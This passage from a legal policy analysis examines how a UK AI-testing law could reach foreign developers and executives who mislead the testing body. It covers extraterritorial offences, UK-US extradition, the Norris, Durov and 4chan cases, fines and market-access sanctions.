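Parliament had already legislated on the question. The law firm Ashurst explains that the CMA's defeat at an earlier stage of the case prompted ministers to write overseas powers into what became the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. The CMA can now send a competition notice abroad if it is investigating the recipient's activities or the recipient has a "UK connection". Gowling WLG's *UK competition law investigations* lists four such connections: being a UK national, living habitually in the UK, being incorporated there, or carrying on business there. Section 111 of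 the Act uses the same list for the CMA's powers over large digital firms.

A similar list would work fairly well in a testing law. It would cover an American developer that sells to British customers and a British engineer working in San Francisco. It might not cover a foreign developer that sold nothing in Britain and kept its strongest model for its own use. Parliament could add such companies to the list, but Britain would have few ways to make them comply.

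### Offences committed abroad

The *Online Safety Act 2023* has the fullest overseas provisions. Under section 204, Ofcom can demand documents held outside the UK and require people outside the UK to attend an interview. Section 205 applies the main information offences, the named senior manager's offence and directors' liability to acts "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", and defines an act to include a failure to act. A court anywhere in the UK can try the case.

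Most of this would transfer easily to model testing. But section 205 does not list the offences in Schedule 12, which protect Ofcom's inspections and audits. That omission matters little when an inspector is in a British office, but it would matter a great deal for a model test, because an engineer in California could cut a London tester's connection to a file in Oregon. A testing law should therefore apply both its tampering and its false-information offences abroad.

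Under the narrower approach in clause 38 of ControlAI's draft Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, nobody commits an offence solely through activities carried out wholly outside the UK. But a person abroad counts as acting in the UK if they direct, control or materially influence activities there. Courts can look at who approved or funded the project or assigned staff to it.

In the earlier example, the American parent's head of research told the London office to send the checkpoint that scored 48% and call it the strongest. Clause 38 would cover her, because she directed what the London staff did. If she instead emailed the testers herself, her lawyers would argue that she had acted entirely in California. Under the clause, an activity counts as British only if a substantial part of the steps takes place in the UK, and an email arriving there may not be enough.

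That gap is probably accidental, since the clause seems to be mainly about where people build dangerous systems. One more sentence, saying that anyone who gives information to a UK authority does so in the UK, would close it. The draft also gives inspectors no express power to demand documents or access from abroad, so they could face the objection the SFO faced in *KBR*.

Ministers may be planning to go further than ControlAI. Smith describes the AI agent clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. The clause may be intended to apply that widely, but regulations covering a company in California would not let British police make arrests there.

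### What the US extradition treaty covers

The State Department summarises the current UK-US extradition treaty, signed in 2003, in the US Senate's *Extradition Treaty with United Kingdom* (2004). Under the treaty's dual criminality rule, the conduct must be a crime punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. The United States cannot refuse to extradite someone because they are American, and the UK has to show only a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the offence.

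The one-year threshold excludes several of the offences described earlier.

| British offence | Maximum sentence | Long enough for extradition? | Closest US federal offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading the testing body (model clause) | 2 years | Yes | False statements, 18 USC 1001: 5 years |
| Destroying records to mislead it (model clause) | 2 years | Yes | Destroying or falsifying records, 18 USC 1519: 20 years |
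| Ignoring an Ofcom information notice | Fine | No | No close match |
| Lying in an Ofcom interview | Fine | No | False statements, 18 USC 1001: 5 years |
| Misleading a financial regulator under section 398 | Fine | No | False statements, 18 USC 1001: 5 years |

Extradition is therefore a practical reason to make the main testing offences punishable by prison, even if British judges would seldom impose a prison sentence. It does not justify doing the same for late replies, because once the United States has agreed to extradite someone for a serious offence, it can also allow them to be tried for a lesser one named in the same request.

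Dual criminality is a less obvious problem, because section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, the false-statement offence mentioned earlier, covers only matters within the jurisdiction of the US federal government. AISI is not part of that government, so lying to it does not breach section 1001.

A court would probably not read the requirement so literally. If it did, neither country could extradite anyone for deceiving the other's officials, because each country's laws protect its own. It makes more sense to ask whether the executive would have committed a crime by telling the same lie to the equivalent American agency, and she would have. The treaty supports this reading because it provides that the two offences need not have the same name or belong to the same category. The argument looks strong, but there is no well-known case of the United States extraditing someone for misleading a British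 regulator about a routine test.

British judges faced a similar question in the case of Ian Norris, a former chief executive of the engineering company Morgan Crucible. The United States wanted to try him for price-fixing and for obstructing the investigation into it. In 2008 the House of Lords refused to allow extradition for the price-fixing, which had not been a crime in Britain at the time. But it rejected his argument that he therefore could not be extradited on the obstruction charges either, according to WilmerHale's *Destruction of Documents May Constitute Grounds for Extradition to United States* (2008).

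Norris then argued that extradition would breach his right to family life. He was 67 and unwell, and his wife's psychiatric condition prevented her from going with him. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2010) and called the obstruction offences "very grave indeed". An American jury later convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice, and he received 18 months in prison.

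*Norris* is helpful because the cover-up was extraditable even though the conduct it concealed was not. Training a dangerous model is not generally a crime in either country, so a British request would also rest entirely on the deception. But *Norris* concerned a criminal investigation and extradition from Britain, and American courts don't have to follow it. An executive's lawyers would argue that misleading a safety tester is much less serious than obstructing a criminal inquiry.

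### Recklessness, and lies told from California

The mental element could be a bigger obstacle to extradition from the United States than the identity of the agency. Under the model clause, an executive is guilty if she recklessly gives false written information, whereas section 1001 requires a knowing and wilful falsehood. American courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but an executive who merely saw a risk that the information was wrong may have committed no American crime. British prosecutors seeking extradition should therefore allege knowledge, and allege recklessness only against defendants they can reach without extradition.

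For an offence committed outside the UK, the treaty requires the United States to extradite if US law would punish similar conduct committed abroad, and otherwise lets the US government choose. A lie should meet the test for mandatory extradition. In *United States v Walczak* (1986), a federal appeals court that covers California applied section 1001 to a false customs declaration made in Canada. British prosecutors could also argue that the offence took place partly in London, where the testers received the letter and relied on it.

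Getting evidence may be a bigger obstacle than the treaty. The letter would be in London, but the score table and the messages about it would mostly be in America. A UK-US agreement lets investigators demand some electronic data directly from companies in the other country, but only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and British investigators can't use it to target people in the United States. They would have to ask the US government for help, which can take months even when that government is willing.

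### Who makes the final decision

An American judge decides whether an extradition request meets the treaty's conditions, but the US Secretary of State decides whether to surrender the person. Under the treaty, the executive branch, not the courts, also decides whether a request is politically motivated. A company executive with political influence in Washington could therefore lose in court and still avoid extradition.

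When the US Senate approved the treaty, it attached a further understanding that the treaty does not oblige the United States to do anything its Constitution forbids, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extradition Between the United States and Great Britain*. A developer might argue that punishing it for what it told a regulator would violate free speech, but that argument is weak if the statement was a lie. In *United States v Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours, but the leading opinion distinguished that law from laws against lying to government officials. The argument would be stronger against a law that forced companies to publish opinions about their models' dangers.

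The US government has used its power to refuse extradition even in a serious British case. In January 2020 it declined to extradite Anne Sacoolas, who had killed a teenage motorcyclist, Harry Dunn, while driving on the wrong side of the road near a base in Northamptonshire. It maintained that she had diplomatic immunity at the time. In 2022 she pleaded guilty by video link from the United States and received a suspended sentence. The immunity dispute makes the case unusual, but it shows that Britain could do little about the refusal and obtained a conviction only because the defendant chose to take part.

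### Telegram and X in France

France has gone furthest in pursuing the heads of foreign technology companies. In August 2024 police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris. Investigating judges placed him under formal investigation for complicity in crimes committed using Telegram, including drug trafficking and the distribution of child abuse images. One of the suspected offences was refusing to give the authorities information they had lawfully requested, which is similar to obstructing a testing body.

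The judges released Durov on €5 million bail and barred him from leaving France. They allowed him some trips to Dubai, where Telegram is based, and lifted the travel restrictions in November 2025 while the investigation continued. He denies wrongdoing.

Durov's arrest seems to have changed Telegram's behaviour long before any trial. In September 2024 the company announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules. Telegram had other reasons to improve its reputation, but the timing suggests that the arrest contributed. France did not need to extradite Durov, and he is a French citizen as well as a resident of Dubai, so no other government had a strong claim to protect him.

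The French case against X has been harder. Paris prosecutors began investigating the social media company in January 2025 over suspected manipulation of its algorithm. In July 2025 X refused to give them access to its recommendation algorithm, calling the investigation political. The prosecutors later widened the case to include Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes produced by Grok, the chatbot built into X. In February 2026 they searched X's Paris office and summoned its owner, Elon Musk, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April.

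Musk did not attend. That month, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had refused to assist the investigation, which it saw as an attempt to regulate free expression on an American platform. The prosecutors could continue without him, since they had material from the Paris office, but they could not question him in America without American help.

The two cases differ mainly in where the executive was. A British testing body with good evidence against a US executive would be in the same position as the French prosecutors in the X case, at least while the executive stayed outside the UK.

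### Ofcom and 4chan

The closest UK example is Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an American message board with no apparent staff or assets in the UK. In 2025 Ofcom demanded a copy of 4chan's assessment of the risks from illegal content, and details of its worldwide revenue. 4chan did not provide them. That October, Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000 for failings that included having no age checks.

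4chan refused to pay the fines. In August 2025 it and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They asked for a ruling that Ofcom's demands violated their free speech rights and had no force in the United States. Ofcom has argued that it is immune from the lawsuit because it is part of a foreign state. If 4chan won, the fines would remain valid in Britain but would be even harder to collect.

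Nobody from 4chan is likely to be prosecuted for ignoring the notices. The offence carries only a fine, so extradition is impossible, and Ofcom has already imposed a penalty, which rules out prosecution.

4chan is only partly comparable to a frontier developer. It gains little from staying on good terms with the British government, while OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices, British customers and reputations for caring about safety. They would probably pay a fine and argue about it in a British court. But 4chan's case gives American companies a model for resisting, and a developer could bring a similar lawsuit within weeks of receiving a notice.

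### Resistance from the US government

American companies can also expect political support. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or regulations burdened American technology companies. In it, he told officials to examine whether British and EU policies encouraged censorship. In December 2025 the State Department banned five Europeans from entering the United States over what it called efforts to censor Americans. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and two Britons who ran organisations that track harmful online content.

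Most of these disputes were about speech, and a law against lying to safety testers has little to do with censorship. The US government may also have some sympathy with safety testing, since it tests frontier models itself. But in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI because it wanted its own review to come first. The US government would be unlikely to extradite an executive who had hidden a checkpoint at its own request.

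American prosecutors could charge an executive who had deceived both governments under section 1001, without any need for extradition. Developers often give the same model to AISI and its American counterpart, so a false statement about it could easily go to both. AISI would have to share its evidence, but would need to keep any compelled answers out of the American case, because *United States v Allen* barred the use of testimony compelled by a foreign government. This is probably the most realistic route to a criminal trial for an executive who lives in California, though it depends entirely on American prosecutors choosing to bring a case.

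### The likely defendants

The estimates below give the chance that an executive based abroad would stand trial in Britain within five years. They are rough judgements, because no close precedent exists. They assume that Parliament has passed the model clause and applied it abroad, that documents show a deliberate lie, and that British prosecutors want to bring the case.

| Defendant | Main obstacle | Chance of a UK trial |
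|---|---|---|
| Director or employee based in London | Proving what they knew | About 75% |
| US executive who keeps visiting Britain | Learning of the investigation and staying away | About 30% |
| US executive who avoids Britain but travels elsewhere | A third country's willingness to make the arrest | About 5–10% |
| US executive who stays in the United States | The US government's decision | Under 5% |
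| Executive in China | No extradition | Under 1% |

A regulator could prosecute only London staff in the ordinary way. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and much of its other leadership work. OpenAI and Anthropic also employ researchers and managers in London, but their most senior executives are in San Francisco.

Google DeepMind's leaders would face a real risk of prison for conduct that would put their American rivals in little personal danger. A company could also reduce its legal risk by moving the staff who choose checkpoints and sign answers out of Britain, which would make testing worse because AISI benefits from having those people nearby.

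US executives who travel to the UK face a greater risk of prosecution than the low chance of extradition suggests. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and less prominent executives often visit London offices. British police could arrest a suspect during a visit, as the FBI arrested Oliver Schmidt of Volkswagen in Miami. But a developer that received pointed questions from the testing body would quickly warn its staff, so police might have only a few weeks to make an arrest.

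Travel elsewhere would also become riskier. Britain can ask EU countries to surrender a suspect under its post-Brexit trade agreement if the offence carries at least 12 months in prison. It can also ask Interpol to circulate a wanted notice, normally only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least two years, a threshold the model clause just meets. Countries that received a request could still refuse, and some would hesitate to arrest the head of an American company. Even so, needing legal advice before every foreign trip would be a serious burden for an executive who runs a global business.

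Prosecuting executives based in China would be much harder. Britain has no extradition treaty with China and suspended its treaty with Hong Kong in 2020. Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens, and since 2021 it has barred companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese engineer who answered the testing body fully might therefore break Chinese law. The witnesses from Arconic's French subsidiary relied on a similar law when they refused to give evidence to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry.

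Lies to AISI matter somewhat less for Chinese models, because several leading Chinese developers release many of their models for download. AISI can test those models without asking anyone, but it can't see the versions the developers keep private.

### Trials without the executive

A court can sometimes try a person who isn't there. In *R v Jones* (2002), the House of Lords upheld the trial of a robber who had absconded while on bail, but said judges should use the power with great care. Jones knew about his trial and chose to miss it. An American executive who had never appeared before a British court would be harder to try this way, because serious cases normally reach the Crown Court only after the accused has appeared before magistrates.

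Parliament could relax those rules for this offence, but it would gain little. The executive would stay in California with a British conviction that most Americans would regard as unfair, and a foreign court would be more reluctant to extradite her if she had no right to a new trial.

Companies are easier to try than executives abroad because they can't be imprisoned, so nobody has to arrest them. If a company sends no representative, the court can enter a plea of not guilty and proceed. Prosecutors could charge the London subsidiary, the American parent or both, using the rules on senior managers described earlier. The subsidiary is the simpler target because it has a British address and British directors, but it would have a good defence if its parent had deceived both it and the testers.

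Convicting the parent company would be useful mainly for the publicity and the effect on government contracts. The Procurement Act 2023 lets public bodies exclude suppliers for several kinds of misconduct, and a testing law could add misleading the testing body to the list. Developers that hope to sell to the health service or the armed forces might care more about being excluded than about the fine.

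### Fines and access to the British market

Fines linked to worldwide turnover don't require an arrest, but the testing body would still have to collect them. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, so it would have to rely on the company's assets in Britain or its wish to keep doing business there. In practice, this limits a fine to what the British market is worth to the company, even if the Act allows more.

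Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of £10 billion and makes 4% of it, or £400 million a year, in Britain. A £100 million fine would be painful, but leaving Britain would cost more. A £1 billion fine, the maximum under an Online Safety Act-style cap, would equal two and a half years of British sales before deducting costs. A developer with few British assets might leave rather than pay. Google would find it harder to leave because it has large offices in London and a British business worth far more than its AI models.

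A British testing law could make fines and notices easier to deliver by adopting a rule from the EU's AI Act. The Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose AI models to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep documents and deal with the authorities. A UK representative should also hold enough money, or an insurance bond, to pay a modest penalty, because one without funds could receive a fine but not pay it.

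Parliament could also allow developers to sell in Britain only if they answer the testing body truthfully. The body might issue a certificate before release, and suspend it if the developer refused a test or gave false information. The Online Safety Act already lets Ofcom ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers or internet providers to stop serving a website that breaks the rules. Similar orders could stop an AI developer from selling to British companies through cloud providers, although some individuals would get around the ban.

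This is the strongest sanction available against a lie by an American executive, because it affects the company immediately and the US government can't veto it. A similar threat from US regulators led Volkswagen to confess. The sanction has two serious weaknesses. It gives the UK no leverage over a model that a developer uses only internally, and it punishes British customers, who may depend on the model to find flaws in their own software.

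*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that no single country could pass an AI law, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Reynolds fears that Britain would lose access to new models if it legislated.

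Reynolds's worry is reasonable if the penalty is a ban, since Britain would be cutting itself off. A shorter, more predictable sanction would be less risky. The Act could delay a model's British release until the developer had corrected its answer and the testers had repeated the affected tests. On the figures above, a three-week delay would cost the developer about £23 million if it lost all its British sales during that time, and much less if customers kept using its older models. That is a weak punishment for an elaborate deception, but it would meet the testers' main need, which is to test the right checkpoint before the public uses it.
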